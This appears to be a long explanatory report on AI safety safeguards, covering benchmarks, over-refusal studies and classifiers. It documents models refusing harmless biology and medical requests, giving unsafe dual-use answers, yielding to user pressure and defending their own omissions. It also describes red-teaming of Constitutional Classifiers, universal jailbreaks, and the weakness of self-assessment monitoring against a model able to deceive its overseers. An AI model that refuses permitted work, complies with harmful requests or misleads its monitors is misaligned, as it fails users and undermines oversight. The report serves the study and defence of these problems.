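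The benchmark also measures utility, which scores helpfulness from 0 to 1 but gives unsafe answers zero. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 0.56, and the average was 0.42. Malicious prompts lower these scores because a safe answer to them can offer little help, but even on dual-use prompts alone, GPT-5.4 scored only 0.63 and the average was 0.48. Most of that shortfall came from unsafe answers. When a model answered both the benign and dual-use versions of a prompt safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower.

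The most awkward result for safe-completions concerns general answers, the kind that OpenAI trains its models to give on restricted subjects.

| Response to a dual-use prompt | Share of responses | Unsafe |
|---|---:|---:|
| General answer on the topic requested | 22.0% | 58.1% |
| Concrete answer to a safer version of the task | 54.2% | 18.7% |
| Direct answer to the request | 21.6% | 52.1% |

Outright refusals were very rare. General answers were unsafe slightly more often than direct ones, possibly because models give them in response to riskier prompts. But leaving out the steps isn't enough to make an answer safe, because an overview can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Turning the request into a safer task worked much better. The true unsafe rates may be higher than those in the table, since the automated grader rated the harm in dual-use answers about 0.7 points lower than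 people did on a scale from 0 to 3.

Small changes of wording also affected whether models answered safely. Across the five phrasings of each dual-use prompt, models gave only safe answers in 53% of cases, only unsafe answers in 21%, and a mixture in 25%. Yuan and colleagues found the same weakness in o3, and it persists in newer models, though most of the 20 models come from developers other than OpenAI.

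Uppaal and colleagues also asked each model what kind of response would be appropriate for the prompts that had drawn unsafe answers. Some models often chose an unrestricted answer, so they had not recognised the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, though it had given unsafe detail when answering. A separate check on the draft might catch failures like GPT-5.4's, but a model that doesn't recognise the risk would be poor at checking its own drafts.

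### A chemistry question

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much toxic gas two household cleaning products would give off in a closed room. Most people who ask this are worried about an accident, but a few may want to hurt someone. A full answer would give quantities that could help those few, and a refusal would leave the worried people without help. A general answer can leave out the quantities and still explain that the products must never be mixed, and that anyone exposed should get into fresh air and call a poison centre.

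The blocking rule extends to this third option. Suppose the probability of harmful use, p, is 1%. Suppose also that a general answer does 5% of the harm of a full one (0.05H) but causes honest users 30% of the loss that a refusal would (0.3B). Its expected loss is p × 0.05H + (1 − p) × 0.3B. The table compares a case where H is 100 times B with one where H is 10,000 times B. All the figures are illustrative.

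| Response | Cost if H = 100B | Cost if H = 10,000B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 1.00B | 100B |
| Refusal | 0.99B | 0.99B |
| General answer | 0.35B | 5.30B |

If H is 100B, which might fit the cleaning products example, answering and refusing lead to nearly the same loss, and a general answer leads to about a third as much. If H is 10,000B, as it might be for a chemical weapon, the general answer leads to over five times the loss of a refusal, because it still carries 5% of a very large harm. It would be better than refusing only if it carried less than 0.7% of the full answer's harm.

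The *OpenSafeIntent* results also suggest that the general answer should address a safer question instead of answering the dangerous one vaguely. For example, exact instructions for storing the products, airing the room and recognising symptoms probably give most people what they need, without explaining even in vague terms what makes the reaction stronger. This is harder in chemistry than in some other fields. Prompts about hazardous substances and about private data had the lowest shares of fully safe sets, while those about harassment and physical violence had the highest. Models also did worse when users wanted an explanation or help with a fault than when they asked for a plan, where the danger is more obvious.

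### Over-refusal in biology and medicine

Training a model to be cautious can make it refuse harmless biology questions. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 biology prompts that they should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that they should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts, more than any other model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless prompts, but many of these models refused few of the dangerous ones (DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6%). The harmless prompts that Sonnet refused were mostly close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous, such as questions about high-level or widely known facts on risky topics.

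Each model responded to each prompt ten times, and all the models refused every time for only 4 of the 398 dangerous prompts. The best open-weight model, GPT-oss 120B, refused only 47.1% of the dangerous prompts, even with its refusal training intact.

A refusal rate can also change without notice. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test in July 2026, a few weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous prompts had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its rate on harmless prompts had hardly changed. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on dangerous prompts had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%. Gemini's refusals had also shifted from replies written by the model to blocks by Google's servers. *BioTIER* counts both, so its figures measure the whole service, not only what the model learned in training.

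Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, found the same difficulty with protein-design prompts that differed only in the protein. Refusal rates across 19 models ranged from almost zero to about 95%. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals gave the same policy reason, which suggested that the prompts were blocked before they reached the model, rather than refused by the model case by case. The paper also argues that the overall refusal rate is a poor measure of safety, and instead subtracts the refusal rate on benign prompts from the rate on dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranked first on this measure but seventh for overall refusals.

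Over-refusal in one medical field is a poor predictor of over-refusal in another. In an extreme case, reported in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 requests to suggest diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, while two older Claude models and GPT-5 refused none. The refusals contained no text, which again suggests a separate filter. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), however, Fable 5 refused only 3 of 610 conversations about mental health, and 18 of the 20 models tested refused none.

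Models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. In *HealMed* (2026), which covers nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of open-ended questions. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 2% in Zulu. In *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 refused 66.8% of the harmless health prompts in the "Hard" set, but these prompts were harmful requests rewritten to be harmless, and the set included only those that at least 10 of 30 models had refused. Most patients will rarely get a refusal, but someone whose harmless question resembles a dangerous one may be refused often, even by a model trained with safe-completions.

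Models refuse some harmless requests partly because of how they are worded. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that AI agents' refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology involved, so they could decline routine research that contained alarming terms and miss a hazard that was visible only in the data. When a model controls a robot, a needless refusal leaves a physical task undone. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

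### When a user mentions suicide

A user might write that they have been thinking about suicide and that nobody would miss them. The user has not asked for anything dangerous, so a refusal protects no one and may leave them alone at the worst moment. A good reply takes the disclosure seriously, asks whether the person is in immediate danger, gives a crisis line that works where they live, encourages them to contact someone they trust, and keeps the conversation open. If the person asks about methods, the model should withhold that information but still give the rest of this support. Under OpenAI's reward, almost all the value of such a reply is indirect help. However, Yuan and colleagues did not report results for self-harm, so their gains on other subjects may not carry over.

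*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) describes two studies from 2025 that found models falling short of this. Santos and colleagues tested six leading models and found that few consistently offered practical support or kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues found that the open model OLMo-2-32b became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of suicide risk, which is the opposite of good clinical practice.

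It is less clear how much harm a refusal does. Earlier research described users who experienced refusals as abandonment, and deaths among users have prompted legislation. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 people, some who used chatbots for mental health support and others who worked in mental health care. On a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users rated the effects of particular refusals at 3.64 on average and professionals at 4.07, both close to neutral. Respondents rated the short-term effects worse than the long-term ones. The sample is small, and only 13 of the users had encountered such a refusal themselves.

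*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of what models do. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and clinicians set weighted criteria for a good reply in each one. The best of 25 models, Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%. Longer replies tended to score higher, and Muse Spark 1.2 fell to seventh place when scores were adjusted for length.

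Models rarely wrote anything harmful. The median model met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians had specified. In a sample of 200 such conversations, the model still mentioned some route to human help in 94.5%, though not always the right one or in its final reply. Models also did no better when the user was closer to acting.

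A test that counts only refusals and harmful answers would miss all of this, and would reward a model for returning no text. One hosted model returned no text in 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress was escalating, but in only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. An answer that opens with a warning can also be unsafe. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) found that models answering people with eating disorders sometimes recommended a specialist and then gave unsafe diet advice.

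Following safety rules is even harder for models in long conversations. Rein and colleagues had testers pressure Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. The model broke at least one safety rule in 18 of them, most often by going along with what the user wanted.

Rein and colleagues also checked whether the models could give the replies that clinicians wanted. They showed each model a criterion it had failed, along with its own reply and one that met the criterion. The models could usually tell which reply met it, but when asked to choose the better reply without seeing the criterion, they mostly chose their own. These failures, weighted by importance, made up 85% of what the models had missed. The models sometimes defended an omission as the right choice, so better training would need people with clinical knowledge to decide what a good reply is before anyone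 rewards it.

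## Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A model trained to refuse harmful requests has to judge a request while answering it, so a prompt that misleads it also gets an answer. Developers often add a separate classifier that scores the conversation for harm and blocks the answer if the score is too high. A harmful answer then reaches the user only if both models fail on the same exchange. The best-documented example is Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic uses to keep its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

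### From written rules to a trained classifier

Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. This is separate from *Claude's Constitution*. In an example from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the group most tightly controlled under the treaty banning chemical weapons.

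A language model then writes examples of prompts and answers that the rules permit or forbid. Each example gets its label from the rule it illustrates, so the developer doesn't have to collect real requests for weapons, which are rare. Anthropic trains a smaller language model on these examples to score new conversations. The permitted examples matter as much as the forbidden ones, because a classifier trained without harmless chemistry, such as homework questions, could learn to flag all chemistry. When the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

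A language model can also apply written rules directly, without training on examples. OpenAI built a model to do this, but reported in 2025 that it needed a lot of time and computing power, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled samples could outperform it.

The first version of Anthropic's system, from early 2025, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computation and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break it, who found one universal jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject. A universal jailbreak is more worrying than a single lapse because someone building a weapon needs answers to many questions.

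### Setting the threshold and stopping an answer

The blocking rule derives a threshold from the harm that each kind of error does. Anthropic's researchers instead started with a fixed refusal rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper on the current system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set each classifier's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of them. Out of 100,000 conversations, it would block the 100 with the highest scores. Hardly anyone in such a collection is asking for weapons, so nearly all of those 100 are false positives. Classifiers are easy to compare this way because they all inconvenience ordinary users equally, but the method doesn't show whether 0.1% is the right rate.

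A developer that worries more about missing harmful content can accept more refusals. Anthropic blocks some harmless and low-risk requests as a precaution. It calls this band of requests the "safety margin" and made it larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models.

The classifier scores the prompt before the main model starts to answer. As the model writes, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens, using everything before it as context, and the answer ends if a score exceeds the threshold. The user may have read the opening by then, so the classifier has to react before the dangerous part. Waiting for the complete answer would give the classifier more context, but no user would see any text until the answer was finished.

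A classifier that can stop an answer midway is harder to train, because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If an answer gives a harmless paragraph of history and then dangerous instructions, the label "harmful" covers both, and simple training would teach the classifier to flag history as harmful. For the part of the current system that checks all traffic, Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight in training to the passages that looked most clearly harmful. They also averaged the scores of neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word could not stop an answer.

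### Reading the prompt and the answer together

The answer "yes, two more should be fine" is harmless if the question was about biscuits and dangerous if it was about sleeping tablets. A classifier that screens only answers must either pass this one in both cases or block it in both. Adding a second classifier that screens only prompts doesn't fully solve the problem, because a prompt and an answer can each look harmless alone but be harmful together.

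Testers exploited this gap in the first version, but their methods also made the model less capable, which limits the danger. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 49% under one method and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this little reassurance, because the loss varied so much between methods that someone might find one that weakens the model even less.

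The researchers replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it, and judges them together. The existing prompt classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, worked well in this role without further training. The researchers also dropped the separate answer classifier, although a developer could keep it alongside the exchange classifier. In testing, the new design had less than half the old one's rate of serious failures, but it cost 50% more to run because a larger model had to read every answer.

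### A cheap check before an expensive one

The next design was a cascade, in which a classifier about one third the size of the main one checked every exchange and passed about 10% of them to the main one for a decision. A false alarm by the smaller classifier only uses some extra computing power, because the user gets a refusal only if the main classifier agrees. The first classifier can therefore be small and wrong fairly often, as long as its errors are mostly false alarms. The main classifier never checks what the first one misses, so Cunningham and colleagues set the first one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections.

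The exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the cascade. Dividing the work between two stages accounts for only part of this saving, because the new second-stage classifier, with its newer model and more efficient software, would have cut compute to a third by itself. The first stage used about 77% of the remaining compute because it read everything.

In the final design, the first stage is a probe that reads numbers the main model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combines the scores of the probe and the classifier in nearly equal parts. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either did alone. This design cut computation another eightfold. In total, it needs about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier, the most computationally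 demanding of the four designs, and about 29 times less than the first version. According to Anthropic, the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### How the designs held up

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design by red-teaming, in which people try to break a system so that its developer can fix it. Participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as the answer from a model with no safeguards. An automated grader measured the detail.

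| Design | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Per 100,000 queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First version, rebuilt | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
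| Cascade with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Participants tested the final system for an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover, and no method that worked on all eight questions. Four such methods were found for the first version, taking 27 hours each on average, and one for the exchange classifier, taking 100 hours.

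These results are good, but the counts are too small to rank the designs confidently. At the first version's rate, 198,000 queries would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The test conditions also differed. The designs guarded different models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference because the classifier matters most. The questions and the payments to participants changed between the second and third tests.

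A more serious caveat is that experts outside the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort, although the programme's participants found none. A clean result from a bounty programme therefore shows only that the system was hard to break for the people who took part, in the time they had. The same limit applies to the final version's clean result.

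Much of the fall in refusals came before the new architecture. Anthropic compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original in 2025, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for their tests, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The final system refused slightly more than the two designs before it. The researchers measured its rate on a month of real traffic to Sonnet 4.5, in a trial where the classifiers scored exchanges but did not block any.

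For weapons, a refusal rate of 0.05% is very easy to justify. Twenty million exchanges would produce 10,000 refusals, nearly all of them mistaken. If one harmful answer is as bad as 10,000 needless refusals, the classifier is worth running if it stops a single harmful answer in those twenty million exchanges. At a refusal rate of 0.38%, it would have to stop one harmful answer in every 2.6 million exchanges.

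None of these figures applies to traffic that bypasses the classifier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers failed to run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, many through vendors with weak screening, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the transcripts with another model, which marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. The company seems to have been lucky, since it concedes that someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired by one of the vendors.

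### Narrow and broad categories

Classifiers are well suited to screening for content about weapons that can cause mass casualties. Specialists largely agree on what should be blocked, so the training labels are consistent. Few people have a legitimate need for the blocked details, and the harm from a miss is so great that even many false positives are acceptable. When a category is broad or disputed, people label the same text differently, and the classifier learns an unclear boundary between what to block and what to allow.

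General moderation, which covers harms such as harassment and hateful language, shows the difference. OpenAI's moderation service returns a separate score for each category of harm (OpenAI, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, 2026). A company can therefore set a stricter threshold for one category than for another, but this doesn't make the categories clearer. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of six models on two broad moderation sets, all the F1 scores fell between about 76% and 83%. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. If both are 80%, one flag in five is wrong and one harmful text in five gets through. GPT-5 did about as well as a far smaller model built for moderation, so greater ability didn't help much, perhaps because people can disagree about the correct labels.

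Cybersecurity is a severe category, and a broad one because much of it is dual-use. In June 2026 Anthropic judged the cyber safeguards on its newest models extremely hard, though not impossible, to break. They are that strong partly because they also block some harmless requests from ordinary users. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. It acknowledged that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless or borderline uses, but it let all users search source code for vulnerabilities.

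A wide margin can also make a classifier meant for a narrow category flag a much broader one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Fable 5's filters switched a user to a weaker model for asking "What is protein?", though Fable 5 later answered the same question normally. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* measures the overall effect on science questions. When testers counted blocked questions as failures, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the safeguards must have blocked more than a third of the questions.

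An average over all traffic hides this kind of concentration. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of all exchanges, and all of those are among the 1% about biology, then it wrongly blocks 5% of biology exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which may be a sign of the same problem. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, reduces the disruption from each false positive because the user still gets an answer. On one set of demanding tasks for agents, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of those it handled itself, and the weaker model completed 17.6% of those passed to it.

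### Ranking images for human reviewers

Sexual abuse images of children are another severe category, and possessing them is a crime in most countries. Companies, including OpenAI on its own services, find known images by matching their digital fingerprints. This method can't recognise new images, including those an AI system has just generated, so companies need a classifier to detect them.

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for child sexual abuse material that other organisations can use for free once OpenAI approves them. OpenAI trained and evaluated it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American organisation that receives reports of such material. One of the classifier's scores indicates whether an image may be AI-generated. Applicants must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to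 Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). The classifier's main use is therefore to prioritise images for human review. A service can also hold back an upload while it waits for that review.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's evaluation of its new classifier on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find about as many abusive ones, so each flag was about twice as likely to be right. This saves reviewers a lot of work and reduces their exposure to images that can be traumatic.

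Early users of the classifier measured different things, so their results can't be combined into one error rate. Reviewers at fal, a company that hosts image generators, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, a video service, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. Because fal's reviewers didn't confirm the other 28% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material, a company should have a person review a flag before accusing anyone of a serious crime.

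OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, which describes how a model was built and how well it works. Such cards are rare for this kind of tool. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, pointed out that, according to the card, the main score detected about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed images of Black children two and a half to four times as often. If real images resemble the test set, abuse of Black children is more likely to go unnoticed.

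Human review can't correct this, because reviewers mostly see what the classifier has flagged. A lower threshold would catch more of the missed images, but a service needs to know the error rates to choose one sensibly. Rodriguez and colleagues note that other developers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can say whether those developers' classifiers do better. They add that American racial categories are a poor measure of how people look, which makes the cause of the gap harder to find.

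Image generators can use classifiers to prevent harm more directly. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes checks on the request, on any pictures the user supplies and on the finished image before the user sees it. Blocking an image at that stage doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing, so a company can do it on weaker evidence than it would need for a report to the authorities.

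### Checking a conversation after the answer

Anthropic's self-assessment method covers a much wider range of misuse than its weapons classifiers. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. After each response, the system adds a short hidden instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. The assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. It also includes a one-sentence reason. The check takes little extra computation because the conversation is still in the model's working memory, so no model has to process it again.

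On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for harms that both missed.

Claude makes the assessment after the user already has the answer, so self-assessment detects misuse but does not prevent the answer that it flags. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), adds that Anthropic also tested self-assessment as a live block, but attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. Unlike a silent flag, a live block shows attackers at once which attempts fail, so they can adjust and try again.

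Anthropic instead groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team. Grouping also makes a 1% false positive rate tolerable, although that rate is twenty times the share of traffic that the weapons classifiers refuse. If the errors are independent, an innocent customer with 50 conversations in a day has about a 40% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance of five or more. The errors often won't be independent, since a toxicologist may ask the same kind of alarming question all day. Someone still has to read the conversations before closing an account.

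Anthropic has used the method to find misuse that its other tools missed. According to 凤凰网, it uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to NCMEC. In September 2026 the method also led Anthropic to a group using Claude's coding tool to automate investment scams. Closing such accounts prevents later harm, but it can't take back what the customer has already received.

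Self-assessment also works better with larger models. In a test of four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a false positive rate of 1%. A model can also recognise kinds of misuse that were absent from its training data. When researchers removed all the fraud examples, the model still caught over 80% of fraud cases. This helps with broad categories of misuse, which no list of examples can fully cover.

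Claude learned to make these assessments by imitating a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it probably misses the same things that model does. Although the system has caught agents taking actions their users hadn't authorised, it is a poor check on Claude's own conduct, because a model that can deceive a user in its answer could deceive Anthropic in its assessment too.

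## Guard models that apply a service's own rules

Nearly every service wants to block instructions for weapons, but most services also have rules that few others share. A bank may forbid its chatbot to recommend particular shares, though such recommendations are normal on an investors' forum. A clinic's chatbot has to discuss overdoses in more detail than a children's game would ever allow. A games forum may want to remove posts that explain how to cheat in a match, but standard lists of harms don't mention cheating at games. In the blocking rule, H and B therefore depend on the service as well as the text.

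A guard model with one fixed list of harms can't fit all of these services. A developer can train a guard model on the language of a particular field, or a service can give a general guard model its own rules as text with each piece of content the model checks.

The choice of rules also affects which of a guard's outputs count as errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports a review by the developers of an open-weight guard model of 1,420 of its apparent errors on public English tests. The reviewers concluded that 77% of the apparent misses were harmless texts mislabeled as harmful, while only 3% of the apparent false positives were mislabeled. Correcting the labels cut the smaller version's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. But the reviewers applied HaloGuard's own rules, so some of the labels they called wrong may be right under different rules.

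### Training a guard on a field's language

In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in an asset's assigned value to allow for risk, so someone who asks how to hide large haircuts is asking for help making assets look safer than they are. A general guard model may not recognize the term and may let the request through. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) use this example in *ExpGuard* to explain why they trained a guard model for finance, medicine and law.

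The researchers collected technical terms from Wikipedia and kept 2,646 after a model and three people removed unsuitable ones. For each term, GPT-4o wrote harmful requests whose danger depended on the technical meaning, and harmless requests about the same subjects. Three models from different companies then assigned each text to one of 13 kinds of harm or to none, and the researchers kept it only if at least two models agreed.

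The finished collection has 58,928 examples, of which 2,275 form the test set. Models generated the field-specific texts, which make up the whole test set and 19,907 of the 56,653 training examples. The other training examples come from real conversations with chatbots and from earlier collections written by people.

| Guard | F1 on requests | F1 on answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5% | 0.6% |
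| Microsoft's Azure filter | 14.1% | 2.6% |
| WildGuard, a general guard model | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| ExpGuard without field-specific training | 85.3% | 92.0% |

ExpGuard beat WildGuard by 8.9 percentage points on requests and by 15.3 on answers. When trained without the field-specific examples, it lost nearly all of its lead on requests but less than one point on answers. Those examples therefore helped mainly with requests, perhaps because a guard can flag an answer that explains how to disguise a loss even if it wasn't trained on the field's jargon. ExpGuard's larger general training set may account for some of the gain on answers.

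The test favours ExpGuard because the same process produced both the test and ExpGuard's field-specific training examples. Of the 2,275 test items, people with relevant professional experience checked only the 964 financial ones. These checkers were co-authors who had worked in banking, and they agreed closely with the models' labels. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence that the medical and legal labels are reliable too, but no doctor or lawyer checked them.

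Some labels are debatable no matter who checks them. One request in the collection is for a way to make a risk-free profit from differences between bookmakers' odds. It is labelled "harmful", although according to the explanation the practice isn't always illegal and part of the problem is that many betting platforms forbid it. A betting company would want to block the answer, while a consumer magazine might want to print it, and knowing more financial vocabulary doesn't help a guard model decide whether to block it.

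A company can go further and train a guard for a single service. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) did this for two services at the bank JPMorgan Chase. One, a search engine for financial reports, needed protection from prompt injection. A bank may define that term broadly enough to include persuading its chatbot to write computer code. The other answered questions about cash management and needed a guard against off-topic questions.

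As with Constitutional Classifiers, a model wrote the forbidden queries for training. A second model classified queries as real or synthetic and explained each classification. The researchers used these explanations to improve the first model's instructions. They then trained a very small model, Gemma 3 1B, on equal numbers of real harmless queries and synthetic forbidden ones.

The guard against prompt injection classified 95% of 581 real queries correctly, compared with 78% for GPT-5.2 working from a written prompt. The off-topic guard classified 76% of 200 queries correctly, compared with 72% for GPT-5.2. Because 154 of those queries were on topic, a guard that passed everything would have scored 77%, but it would have caught no off-topic queries. The off-topic guard caught some, and its average F1 over the two classes was 0.66, compared with 0.45 for GPT-5.2.

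### Giving the guard the rules as text

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the company's open-weight model for applying written rules, which needs no retraining when the rules change. The model takes a policy along with each text it judges, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The games forum could write a new rule about cheating and apply it the same day.

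The rules have to be clear enough for the model to follow. ROOST and OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't break the policy, and short examples close to the line between the two. The policy should state which rule takes priority in a conflict, send unclear cases to a person, and avoid words like "generally". Early tests suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000.

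*BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps to show a guard the relevant rule. Its test included requests that broke rules from AI laws and official guidance in 13 jurisdictions but sounded like routine professional enquiries. Ten existing guards judged the requests without seeing the rule. Nine caught at most 21% of the violating requests. The tenth caught 47% but also flagged 45% of the acceptable ones. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard, which saw the rule, caught 72% of the violating requests and flagged almost none of the acceptable ones.

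That comparison involves different models, so Zhao and colleagues also tested their own guard with and without the rule, using only rules it had not been trained on. It caught 56% of the forbidden requests without the rule and 72% with it. On rules it had been trained on, it caught 97%, though it also flagged 19% of acceptable requests. Training a guard on a rule still works better than giving it an unfamiliar rule, but the training is worth the effort only if the rule stays the same for long enough.

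Operators rarely know in advance which of a service's rules will apply to a text, so the guard usually has to check all of them. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test with several policies at once, in which a model succeeded on a text only if it judged the text correctly under every policy. The 120b model did so for 46.3% of texts and GPT-5 for 43.2%. Even though OpenAI runs its internal version of the model as the second stage of a cascade, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches.

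### A rule, an exception and a condition

Suppose a bank gives its chatbot this policy:

1. Do not recommend a particular investment.
2. Exception: rule 1 does not apply if the bank has the customer's risk profile on file, but the chatbot must then state the investment's main risk.
3. Condition: if the customer will need the money within a year, refer them to a human adviser.

If a customer asks a chatbot where to put savings and it drafts an answer that names a fund, whether that answer is acceptable depends on the rest of the conversation.

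| Risk profile on file? | Money needed within a year? | Rest of the draft | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Nothing more | 1 |
| Yes | No | States the main risk | None |
| Yes | No | Nothing more | 2 |
| Yes | Yes | States the main risk | 3 |
| No | Yes | Nothing more | 1 and 3 |

In the last case, the guard has to detect that the draft recommends an investment, check that the exception doesn't apply, and take into account that the customer mentioned buying a house in six months. Reporting only rule 1 still gives the service a good reason to block the draft, but the service needs the full list of broken rules to repair it. If it only deleted the name of the fund, the customer would be left without a referral to an adviser.

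Ordinary code can check whether the bank has a risk profile, so developers compile some policies for agents into code. Deciding whether a sentence amounts to a recommendation still takes judgement.

### Naming every broken rule

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on policies like this one but much longer. The benchmark has 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each with three versions of a policy. The first version has about 16 rules that the model can judge separately. The second adds exceptions and conditions, for a total of about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules, expressed through an invented framework with its own concepts and terms, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about harm.

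A model gets credit for an exact match only if it names all the broken rules and no others. The researchers tested some models both with the whole policy at once and with one rule at a time. In the one-rule test, the model also received the parts of the policy that affected that rule.

| Model and method | Single rules | Exceptions and conditions | Unfamiliar framework |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
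| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
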